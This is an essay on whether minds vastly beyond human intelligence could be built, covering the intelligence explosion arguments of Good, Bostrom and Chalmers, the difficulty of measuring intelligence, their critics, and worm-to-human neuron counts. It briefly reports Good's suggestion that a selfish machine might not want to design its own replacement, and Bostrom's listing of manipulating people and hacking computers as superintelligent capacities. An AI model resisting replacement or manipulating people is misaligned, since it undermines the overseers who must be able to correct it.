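# Could an intelligence far beyond the human level be created? Self-improving machines, enhanced humans and selective breeding

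## What the question means and how such a gap could be measured

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, whatever it is made of. Since the 1950s mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether people could create one, by building machines or by altering human beings. In the strongest version of the idea, such a mind could be as far above us as we are above a worm. That gap is much larger than machines would need to overtake us, so expecting them to overtake us is not by itself a reason to expect a gap that large.

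In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, raised the milder possibility that a machine might think more intelligently than we do. He said we should "feel greatly humbled" even if we kept the machine subservient by cutting the power at the right moments (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture at IBM, where he predicted an "explosion" once engineers had a machine good enough to put to work designing a better one. Good (1962) added that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

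Later writers quote the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits this short passage with the subject's basic argument. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds a step that Good left implicit, which is that the process has to repeat, with one system building a second, the second a third, and so on. Researchers now call that loop recursive self-improvement. Critics dispute whether a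 better designer must lead to an explosion. Even if Good's argument is right, it describes the size of the gap only as "far".

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warned readers against picturing a superintelligent machine as a scientific genius next to an average person. He wrote that it "might be closer to the mark" to think of the machine as smart in the way that an average human is "smart compared with a beetle or a worm". He offers this comparison tentatively and gives no measurement to support it, basing it instead on the advantages of digital hardware and software. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, lists these advantages in *Superintelligence 5*: components ten million times faster than neurons, signals that travel about two million times faster, room for far more components than a skull can hold, better memory, and programs that their owners can edit and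 copy. Most of these advantages concern speed and size, which may not be what separates a person from a worm.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. His example is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, running ten thousand times faster than the original. It could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four hours at that speed equal about four and a half years of human thinking.

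A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any present-day organisation. Bostrom imagines a planet, MegaEarth, with our communication technology but a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. The example assumes that discoveries keep pace with the supply of talent, which a commenter under Grace's post denied. Using four lists of significant advances, he calculated that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between one thousand and ten thousand from 1800 to 2000. His count was informal, and other readers replied that earlier scientists had simply taken the easy discoveries. Still, we can't assume that intellectual output would grow in proportion to population.

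A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, in Bostrom's words, "vastly qualitatively smarter". He illustrates this with abilities that some minds have and others lack. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune, though they are normal in most other respects, so ordinary musical perception must depend on some specialised circuitry. Language presumably does too. Bostrom suggests that there may be similar talents no human has, and that if we gained one as useful as language, we would count as superintelligent.

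A gap as large as the one between humans and worms requires a difference in the quality of intelligence, not just in speed or numbers. Running a worm's nervous system a million times faster would make the worm quicker but would not enable it to do geometry, and a million worms could not do geometry either. Bostrom makes much the same point with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than we do, and ants live in large, orderly societies, yet none of them plans or reasons abstractly as people do. Intensive training has not brought chimpanzees or dolphins close to human language.

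Bostrom sets the threshold for the quality form at the gap between humans and chimpanzees, elephants or dolphins, which is much smaller than the gap between humans and worms. A machine could meet that threshold and still fall far short of a worm-sized gap. A fast enough mind, or a large enough group of minds, might also eventually work out how to build a qualitatively better one, so Bostrom argues that all three forms have the same "indirect reach". The advantages in speed and size on Grace's list are therefore relevant to the worm comparison, but only on the assumption that better kinds of mind are possible and that thinking faster would lead to their discovery.

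People have proposed several ways of getting there.

- Selective breeding would raise intelligence over many generations by having the highest scorers become the parents of the next generation.
- Embryo selection would have parents choose, among embryos made in the laboratory, the one with the best polygenic score, a prediction that sums the small effects of many genetic variants.
- Gene editing would rewrite chosen variants directly.
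- Drugs would change the chemistry of a brain that has already grown.
- Implants would connect a living brain to a computer.
- Brain emulation would scan a brain in enough detail to run it as a program.
- Recursive self-improvement would leave the work to AI systems that build their successors.

Bostrom adds better networks and organisations as a route to superintelligence, which he expects to help mainly by speeding up work on the other routes. He thinks biological enhancement is clearly feasible but would yield "relatively weak forms of superintelligence" at best. He thinks implants are unlikely to produce superintelligence and that AI will probably do so first.

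### Why the usual scales do not reach

IQ can't serve as a single scale for measuring the distances between a worm, a person and a machine, because an IQ score is based on a person's rank among other people. Psychologists give a test to a large sample of people, find where a given person falls in the order, and convert that position into a point on a bell curve with an average of 100 and, on most tests, a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 means that the person did better than about 98 people in 100. The top scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 1,000 would be sixty standard deviations above the average, which roughly one person in 10<sup>784</sup> would reach, while the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. No population could be large enough for anyone to hold that rank, so "an IQ of 1,000" has no defined meaning.

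Bostrom also argues that even if somebody established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. We can learn something about people from their IQ scores because researchers have found that those with an IQ of 130 do better at school and in demanding jobs than those with an IQ of 90. Nobody has such evidence for a score in the thousands, and the machine might have little more than a set of tricks for solving test questions.

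Measures designed for AI systems do not depend on a ranking of humans, but they have other problems. The research organisation Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score based on its results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A statistical procedure estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so that success on harder tests goes with a higher score. The scores rank the models and show the distances between them, but the scale has no natural zero. Ratios of scores are therefore meaningless, as they are for temperatures in Celsius, and a model at 150 is not a fifth more intelligent than a model at 125.

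The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, looks sturdier because its unit is the hour. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, often one half. Ord points out that it behaves rather like an engineering measure, the mean time between failures. If a machine that fails once in a hundred hours is improved until it fails once in a thousand, its mean time between failures grows tenfold, but its chance of getting through any given hour rises only from about 99% to 99.9%. If it never failed, its mean time between failures would be infinite and its chance of getting through each hour would be 100%. An infinite time horizon would likewise mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task in METR's collection, not infinite intelligence. Ord thinks such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to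 go on learning. The time horizon also can't cover tasks that no human could ever finish, because they have no human working time to measure.

Behind these separate faults Ord sees a general one. Suppose that everyone agreed on the correct order of all minds from least to most intelligent. (They do not. The AI researcher François Chollet, for one, takes intelligence to be the efficiency with which a system learns new abilities, so that a system which needed vast amounts of data to get good would rank low.) It would still be unclear which numbers to attach to the places in that order. Ord's example is chess. Underneath the familiar Elo ratings lies a simpler quantity, playing strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, with some constants added for historical reasons, and on the usual scale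 400 points correspond to a factor of ten in the odds. Here is what happens to an imaginary program that gains 100 Elo points a year, leaving draws aside:

| Year | Elo rating | Playing strength | Expected wins in 1,000 games against its year-0 self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 | 500 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 10 | 909 |
| 8 | 2,800 | 100 | 990 |
| 12 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 999 |

The rating climbs in a straight line. Strength grows exponentially. The count of wins shoots up and then flattens, as though progress had almost stopped. All three columns describe the same program playing the same games, and Ord doubts that there is always a fact of the matter about which scale is the natural one. In symbols, if a measure *A* grows exponentially, so that d*A*/d*t* = *kA*, then *B* = log *A* satisfies d*B*/d*t* = *k*, which is steady linear growth. (Whether a measure reaches infinity in finite time does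 survive this change of scale, as Ord goes on to show.)

This affects some claims about AI much more than others. The claim that a system exceeds humans at a task is only about order, so it holds however the scale is stretched. The claim that progress is speeding up depends on the scale, so it means little until the speaker has said which scale they are using and why. Popular comparisons of distance are affected most. Bostrom, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, an illustration that Brundage (2015) highlights in his review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*. This may well be true in some sense, but comparing the gaps requires a way to measure them, and Brundage notes that the field has no robust consensus on what intelligence is, let alone on its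 units.

### What would count as a worm-sized gap

Bostrom gives up on scores and asks instead what a system can do. He lists six tasks: improving intelligence itself, planning towards distant goals, manipulating people, breaking into computers, inventing technology and producing wealth. A full superintelligence would greatly excel at all six. This test is workable for superintelligence but too easy for a gap as wide as the one between humans and worms, because humans already do all six tasks, and a machine could be enormously better at each without being that different from us.

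A worm cannot represent the problem of finding a good chess move, because nothing in its few hundred nerve cells stands for a rook, a rule or an opponent. This suggests testing for a gap between two minds by asking whether the greater one solves whole classes of problems that the lesser one cannot represent at all. To apply the test, we could give the lesser mind more time, more copies of itself and a patient teacher. None of these would help the worm, but if any of them lets a lesser mind catch up, the difference was one of speed, numbers or education.

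The test is harder to pass than it looks when applied to humans, because we have language and notation. Nobody can picture a ten-dimensional space, yet mathematicians routinely work in such spaces, and a person with amusia can read a score or study the physics of a melody. We may be able to at least write down any problem a superior mind could solve. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* goes further and denies that intelligence lies on one continuous scale, arguing that language marks a break between animal cleverness and ours.

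A more practical test is whether people can understand the answers the greater mind gives them. They might have found an answer themselves given another decade, or they might never have found it but be able to follow it once somebody explains it. Both cases are compatible with a machine that is merely very good, and the second is common among students of a great mathematician. A stranger case is an answer that people can confirm, because a proof-checking program accepts it or the device works, but whose reasoning no one can follow, even in pieces and with years to study it. One such answer would prove little, since calculators already outperform us at arithmetic and bats at interpreting sonar, and nobody considers either a superior mind. If it happened in many fields, and teaching never closed the gap, the comparison with other animals would begin to seem apt.

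A worm on a laboratory dish is worse off than that, because it cannot confirm the experimenter's results or notice that there is an experiment. People on the lower side of such a gap would see outcomes they could not explain, and might attribute them to luck.

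## Arguments about whether minds far above ours are possible

Nobody can experiment on a mind that does not exist yet, so much of the debate has relied on arguments from physics, the theory of computation, and what a good designer can do. The simplest argument is that the brain is a physical object with definite limits of speed and size, and no known law of physics imposes the same limits on a machine.

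### How much room there is above the brain

Some of the digital advantages Grace lists can be measured. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while the transistors in an ordinary processor switch a few billion times a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so a signal takes a little over a millisecond to cross the 15 centimetres of a human brain. Light covers about 375 kilometres in that time. The skull limits a human brain to about 1.4 litres, a limit that doesn't apply to a data centre. Copying a trained program takes an afternoon, while raising and training a human expert takes two decades or more.

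Comparing single components overstates the machine's advantage, though. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires, so a computer needs many transistors, switching many times, to do the work of one neuron. Comparing energy use is fairer. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the least energy an ordinary computer must use to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and on that power a machine at Landauer's limit could erase nearly 10<sup>22</sup> bits a second. The brain's connections pass very roughly 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second. Even if each signal did the work of a thousand bit operations, a machine at the limit could do several thousand times as much as the brain for the same energy, though no existing technology comes near that limit.

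The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, concludes that human brains are nowhere near the most intelligent arrangement of matter that the known laws of physics allow. He may well be right, but he offers this as an impression, without deriving it. The physical figures can't settle the question either, because they are counts of operations and don't show what a better-organised set of operations could achieve.

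Another question is whether speed and numbers alone could produce a mind far above ours. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers stipulated that a mind does not become more intelligent merely by running faster. In a later reply to his critics, he allowed that speed might still make a mind far more capable. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and suggested that the gap between it and us would be at least as large as that between a human and a dog.

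The example assumes a very large speedup. Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so even minds that gained the full ten-millionfold advantage of transistors over neurons would need sixteen seconds. The Manhattan Project also spent much of its time building reactors and uranium plants, which nobody can speed up by thinking harder. More importantly, the comparison with a dog fits how much a faster mind gets done, but not how much it can understand. Given enough years, people could follow everything that a sped-up team of physicists had worked out, whereas a dog never could. The argument from physical room therefore makes a strong case for minds much faster and more numerous than ours, but a weaker one for minds of a different quality.

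### Chalmers's argument in steps

To get from speed to quality, one needs some reason to think that intelligence can build on itself. Chalmers set out such a reason more carefully than Good had, with separate names for the stages. AI, in his usage, is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ exceeds that person by at least as wide a margin as the person exceeds a mouse. The argument then runs:

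1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also carries the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go on. So Chalmers is claiming only that superintelligence is within reach, not that it will arrive whatever people do. He defines AI++ by the gap between humans and mice. A mouse has tens of millions of neurons and a worm has a few hundred, so AI++ could exist while a system as far beyond us as we are beyond a worm was still a long way off.

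Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with an argument from brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning that its parts obey physical laws; that people will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce the brain's behaviour; and that a system that behaves as intelligently as a human counts as AI. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who have foresight should manage it faster. Commentators objected that evolution may have succeeded only by extraordinary luck, and that any species able to ask the question would be one of the lucky ones. Chalmers therefore reduced the evolutionary argument to a supporting role.

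The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. He points out that ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain need not be more intelligent. Machine learning probably is, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

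The argument depends most on its third premise. Suppose a machine is more intelligent than its creator by some ratio δ, say 1.1, and each machine can build a successor better than itself by the same ratio. After *n* generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of δ<sup>*n*</sup>, so 49 generations at 10% each are enough for a hundredfold increase. Chalmers justifies the repeated step by assuming a *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

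Even a mild failure of that thesis changes the result completely. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded forever, those gains never total more than about 21%. The same first step therefore leads to a mind a hundred times as intelligent as the original if the thesis holds, but only to one about as far ahead as a bright student is of an ordinary one if gains shrink this way, assuming such ratios mean anything.

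Chalmers has a partial answer to that last doubt. He admits that for any measure on which his argument works, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithm, on which it fails, so he restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive sense of "far greater". He also shows that the argument can be made without the word "intelligence". It needs only a capacity that helps to increase itself, such as programming ability, and a second capacity that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which rises when the first rises far enough. The argument also doesn't need the thesis to hold to infinity, because forty or fifty good steps would be enough.

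He sorts the ways in which the process could fail into three groups.

- Structural obstacles would stop intelligence from building on itself. We might be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, or not quite clever enough to start the process, or the gains might shrink from one generation to the next.
- Correlation obstacles would leave the explosion without much interest, because the machines became marvellous programmers and no better at science, war or politics.
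- Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, such as disasters, shortages, and a lack of will among people or machines to build the next system.

Chalmers thinks the most likely of these obstacles is that people or machines will decline to continue. I expect most readers of his paper to worry more about shrinking gains, and he gives little evidence that gains won't shrink.

His evidence is Alan Turing, who was only a fairly small amount better at design than an average human and yet designed a computer, while the average human designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replies that this is a single observation from the first years of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example conflates intelligence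 with design ability. It is also unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything. These are good objections, but they leave the proportionality thesis unproved without showing that it is false.

### Are humans already universal?

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, denies that any mind could be as far above ours as ours is above an ant's. In *David Deutsch*, he tells the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expects AI to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people because a human brain is Turing-complete, which means that it can run any program that any computer can run, given enough time and memory. He argues that two such machines can differ only in speed and memory, and that these differences need not last, because people can use the technology behind a faster computer to speed up their own thinking.

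Deutsch is not sceptical about AI. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Walker suggests to him that, on his view, the universality of computation implies that human-like AI must be possible. Deutsch claims that such an AI would be a person like us, able to create the same explanations as we can and no others.

Deutsch told Patel that the astronomer Martin Rees disagrees with him. Rees thinks apes cannot comprehend quantum mechanics, and that extraterrestrials with the right specialised brain hardware might comprehend something we cannot. Deutsch replies that any specialised piece of brain is still only a computer that receives and sends signals, so an engineer could in principle build an artificial version and connect it to somebody who lacked it.

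I don't think this rules out a worm-sized gap, because a mind that "can run" a program may be too slow to finish it or unable to understand the result. A patient clerk with a pencil could in principle carry out a superintelligence's program step by step. But at one step a second, a program of 10<sup>15</sup> steps would take about 32 million years, and the clerk might understand none of the result. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog essay, makes the related argument that Deutsch confuses what a machine could compute in principle with how well it performs. All Turing-complete computers are universal in his sense, but nobody thinks they are equally capable.

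Chalmers made a similar point against the logician Selmer Bringsjord, who had argued from the theory of computation that ordinary machines could never produce AI++. Chalmers answered that if human minds are ordinary computer programs, then so are the minds of mice, apes and Einstein. A very wide range of intelligence fits inside one class of computers, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think people are near the top of that range.

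Deutsch would attribute the difference between Einstein and a mouse to software. He told Patel that an ape could probably run a fully human mind if somebody could rewire its neurons to install one. This implies that two brains with the same general kind of hardware can differ vastly in understanding. To rule out a further gap above us, Deutsch has to add that the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, and that we have it. Patel raised the example of a cat that works out that it can open a door by jumping on the handle, without having seen it done. If the cat has some limited creativity, ours may have limits too. Deutsch replied that the cat is only running a sophisticated program supplied by its genes. That could be so, but it is a conjecture about creativity, and the theory of computation does not imply it.

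Even if Deutsch is right about creativity, an unaided human could still need a million years to reach what a machine reaches in a day, and the human's memory might fill up long before then. Patel doubted that anyone could expand the brain as easily as Deutsch supposes. I think Deutsch's argument supports the claim that people need not stay behind machines, provided that they can add the same hardware and software to themselves. It is one of the most encouraging arguments in the literature for the human routes to superintelligence.

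### Environment, complexity and chance

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficient learning, argues that intelligence depends on its environment and culture. A child raised without language or schooling would have much the same neurons as a mathematician but almost none of the mathematician's abilities. On this view, improving only the brain or only the program improves one part of a larger system and may not raise intelligence much.

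Several commentators on Chalmers's paper raised versions of this objection. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield feared that AI would lack understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen that it would lack a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn that it would lack a culture. Chalmers answers that engineers can supply whatever turns out to be missing. They can put an AI in a robot, surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain, which would take more computing power.

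This seems to me a sufficient answer to the claim that superintelligence is impossible, but it gives less reason to expect rapid progress. Machines can begin with the written record of human culture, but people already have that record, and as Thorstad observes of the Library of Congress, it has helped us only up to a point. To go well beyond it, machines would have to build up a culture of their own, partly by acting in the world and waiting for the results.

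A more serious objection is that problems may get harder faster than minds get better. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who sees good mathematical reasons why AI research could run into "a kind of wall" of exponentially growing complexity. Bengio suggests that humans may already be near this limit, which would explain why elephants and whales are not superintelligent despite their bigger brains. Computers would then end up about as smart as people, but with quicker access to knowledge. If humans are near such a limit, no route will lead to quality superintelligence. Bengio offers this as a hypothesis and says that nobody knows enough to do more than guess. Elephants and whales are weak evidence for it, since they show only that a bigger brain isn't sufficient for superintelligence.

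Such a limit has a real mathematical basis. Suppose the work needed to solve a puzzle doubles with each added piece. A machine a million times faster than ours could then handle only about twenty more pieces in the same time, because twenty doublings make about a million. Computer scientists suspect, but have not proved, that many practical problems behave like this in the worst case, including finding the shortest route through a long list of cities. But people seldom need the perfect answer to the worst case. Because real maps have structure, programs can find routes through thousands of cities that are only a few per cent longer than the shortest. Much of what we call intelligence is finding such structure, and nobody has shown that humans have found most of it.

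Chaos puts a different kind of limit on thought. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small error in the starting measurements grows exponentially. If the error begins at size *e* and grows at rate λ, it reaches a harmful size *E* after a time

*T* = (1/λ) ln(*E*/*e*).

When errors grow exponentially, the length of a reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of the measurements' precision. If errors double every two days, measurements a million times finer extend the forecast by only about forty days. No mind, however intelligent, could predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year, and the same may be true of wars, markets and fashions. An enormously intelligent planner might therefore do little better than a good human planner where the outcome depends on luck.

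The planner might still be far above us in other areas. A meteorologist faces the same chaotic atmosphere as a worm, but can use satellites to forecast the weather. Agents can also get round unpredictability by watching and correcting as they go, as a pilot does in gusty air, or by building things that the weather can't disturb. Limits that apply to every possible mind, including the limits on what any computer can prove, mean that there is a ceiling, but they would count against a mind as far above us as we are above worms only if we were already close to it.

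### Objections to a fast rise

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come near human intelligence, and he does not claim that anything physical prevents them from going further. He questions whether growth in intelligence would stay fast while intelligence increases many times over, as an intelligence explosion requires. He cites world population as a warning against assuming that fast growth will last. In 1960 researchers published a model, fitted to the growth of that period, in which population became infinite by 2026. It is now 2026, about eight billion people are alive, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around eleven billion.

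Thorstad expects growth to slow for several reasons. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so each further improvement tends to take more work than the last, a pattern known as diminishing returns. Machines may be better researchers than people, he says, but they would face the same increasingly hard problems. Building chips and power stations also takes time and materials. Finally, the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit how fast the whole can go. For example, if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time without limit but can't shorten the remaining tenth, the algorithm runs at most ten times faster.

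The same arithmetic applies to research that depends on experiments. If researchers in a field spend 90% of their time thinking and 10% waiting for cells to grow or particles to collide, making their thinking ten thousand times faster would speed up the field only about ten times. A cleverer researcher could also shorten the waiting by choosing better experiments, running many at once and getting more from old data. Mathematics and much of programming involve little waiting, but a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years can't be finished sooner, however clever its designer.

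I find one of Thorstad's arguments less convincing than the rest. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. But the survey measured performance in chess and Go by Elo rating, and, as in Ord's chess example, a linear rise in Elo amounts to exponential growth in playing strength, so the results can be described as either linear or exponential growth.

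His argument is stronger when he asks what it means to call a mind many times as intelligent as ours. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would claim that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Anyone who predicts a mind a thousand times as intelligent as ours needs to explain the scale they are using.

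Thorstad raises a similar objection to Bostrom, who calculates the rate of progress by dividing the effort spent on improving a system by the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom can make the result go to infinity within eighteen months only by assuming that improvement gets easier as the system gets more intelligent. He bases this assumption on the history of computer hardware, treating the research effort behind it as roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the effort needed for each doubling rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

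Others doubt that a single project could get far ahead of the rest. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, thinks "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good components, so there is no single place to improve it. Brundage adds that Grace looked for evidence that spending more money on a technology reliably speeds up its development and found surprisingly little.

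These arguments are much weaker against the possibility of a large gap than against its opening quickly. Thorstad points out that a quantity growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. He means this to show how far ordinary growth falls short of an explosion, but 350 years is a short time in the history of intelligence on Earth. His case would count against the possibility of a gap as large as the one between worms and humans only if diminishing returns were so steep that progress effectively stopped.

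### What carries over to enhanced humans

Bengio's wall, the computation that hard puzzles require, chaos and the time experiments take would hold back a genetically enhanced person as much as a machine. The objection from environment and culture applies less to enhanced people, since they would grow up with bodies, families and schools. But they would benefit little from the gap between what the brain does and what physics allows. Chalmers expects any enhancement that keeps a biological core to be limited by the speed of neurons and perhaps by the brain's architecture, so he thinks enhanced brains would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion. He stipulates that a person with an intelligent enough implant counts as AI+.

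Each round of improvement would also take much longer for people than for software. If each generation of enhanced humans could make the next one 10% more intelligent, the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold gain would take about 1,200 years at 25 years each. Hanson suggested that people might reach that level without enhancement, since average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century. Chalmers replied that three centuries at that rate would add 90 points, which might produce people more intelligent than anyone now alive, but the gap between them and us would be far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse.

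A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley applied Good's argument to education. A superteacher is defined as one who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teachers can teach other teachers, a superteacher could train still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Schools have trained teachers for a very long time without such an explosion. Chalmers suspects that a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limited capacity of the pupils' brains would lead to diminishing returns anyway. AI designers may avoid the second problem, because they can increase the capacity of the systems they build.

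## What the difference between worms, apes and humans shows

Evolution has already produced a large gap in intelligence between worms and humans. Biologists can study worms, humans and many animals in between to ask what changed, how long each change took, and how much of the human advantage comes from the individual brain.

### A worm with 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, the worm biologists know best, is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long that eats microbes in rotting fruit. Its usual, hermaphrodite form has 302 neurons. Researchers used electron microscopes to trace about 5,000 synapses between them, where one cell passes chemical signals to another, and about 600 direct electrical junctions. As *Japanese studies on neural circuits and behavior of Caenorhabditis elegans* points out, the worm uses the same major chemical messengers as mammals, so the chemistry of single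 nerve cells explains little of the difference between a worm and a person.

The worm can learn. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes an experiment in which worms crawled through a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. After five trials the experimenters took the food away, and the worms still tended to choose the side where it had been. For *Insulin Signaling and Dietary Restriction Differentially Influence the Decline of Learning*, researchers briefly starved worms and then fed them in the presence of butanone, a chemical whose smell normally attracts them only weakly. After one session, butanone attracted them much more strongly. The training worked only when the food and the smell came together, so the worms had learned to associate the two and had not merely got used to the smell. Half an hour of training was enough to produce the full effect.

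Worms also learn within a few hours to avoid the smell of harmful bacteria, according to *Microfluidic Approaches for Manipulating, Imaging, and Screening C. elegans*. Their memory for temperature is less certain. Worms raised with food at 16, 20 or 25°C later seek out that temperature, apparently for several hours, but *Appetitive Olfactory Learning and Long-Term Associative Memory in Caenorhabditis elegans* notes that other researchers looked for a lasting link between temperature and food and found none.

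In each of these experiments, the worm ends up moving towards or away from something it could already sense. None of them requires it to count, copy another worm's solution, or let one thing stand for another. It is hard to prove that an animal can't learn something, because the experimenter may have chosen a bad test, but nobody seriously expects a better test to show that worms can do arithmetic.

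The worm may resemble one of our ancestors, but it isn't one. Its line has been evolving for as long as ours and has done well with 302 neurons. Natural selection favours more intelligence only where it leads, on balance, to more offspring.

### A scaled-up primate brain

Textbooks long gave the human brain 100 billion neurons, usually without citing a source. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues developed a way to check, which is to break brain tissue down into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei and count the nuclei. Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *The Remarkable, Yet Not Extraordinary, Human Brain*, gives an average of 86 billion neurons for humans and predicts 28 billion for chimpanzees from the size of their brains. Even the human figure is uncertain, as Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compared several studies and found estimates from 61 to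 99 billion.

| Animal | Neurons | Multiple of the worm's number |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | 1 |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 460 |
| Honeybee | about 1 million | about 3,300 |
| Capuchin monkey | 3.7 billion | about 12 million |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion (predicted) | about 93 million |
| Human | 86 billion | about 285 million |

Starting from the worm, it takes about 28 doublings to reach the human number. Fewer than two of those doublings separate us from chimpanzees.

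Brain size is a poor guide to how many neurons an animal has, because different groups of mammals pack their neurons at different densities. When a rodent species evolves ten times as many neurons, the neurons also get bigger, and the brain becomes 35 times as large. In primates, the same increase makes the brain only about 11 times as large. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that a capuchin monkey with a 52-gram brain has more than twice as many neurons as a capybara, a giant rodent, with a 75-gram brain. A rodent brain as heavy as ours would have about 12 billion neurons, and a typical primate brain of that weight would have 93 billion. We have 86 billion, close to the primate figure, which is why Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain. Our large cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, holds only 19% of our neurons, a similar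 share to that in many other mammals.

More neurons do not always mean more intelligence, evidently because their location matters as well as their number. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The rest of the elephant's brain has about 6 billion, while the human cortex alone has 16 billion.

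The step from apes to humans remains puzzling. Herculano-Houzel estimates that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, which have about three times as many as baboons, yet we seem to be further ahead of gorillas than they are of baboons. She suggests that ability may rise exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, or that it may jump when the number passes some threshold. This is a conjecture, and we would see the same pattern if much of our lead came from something other than the number of neurons. She also warns against applying the comparison to individual people, since brain size has no significant correlation with general ability within families.

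### How long each step took

Fossils show that animals with complex bodies spread during the Cambrian explosion, a little under 550 million years ago. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) estimates that it took about 50 million years to get from mouse-like ancestors to humans, though other estimates are longer. Our last common ancestor with chimpanzees lived about 6 million years ago. On these rough figures, evolution took some 500 million years to get from the Cambrian animals to something like a mouse, 44 million more to reach an ape, and another 6 million, about 1% of the total, to get from that ape to humans.

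If the evolutionary step from apes to humans produced most of what humans can do and apes cannot, then a very small change seems to have had a large effect. How small the change really was depends on whether it took place inside individual brains.

### Toddlers against apes

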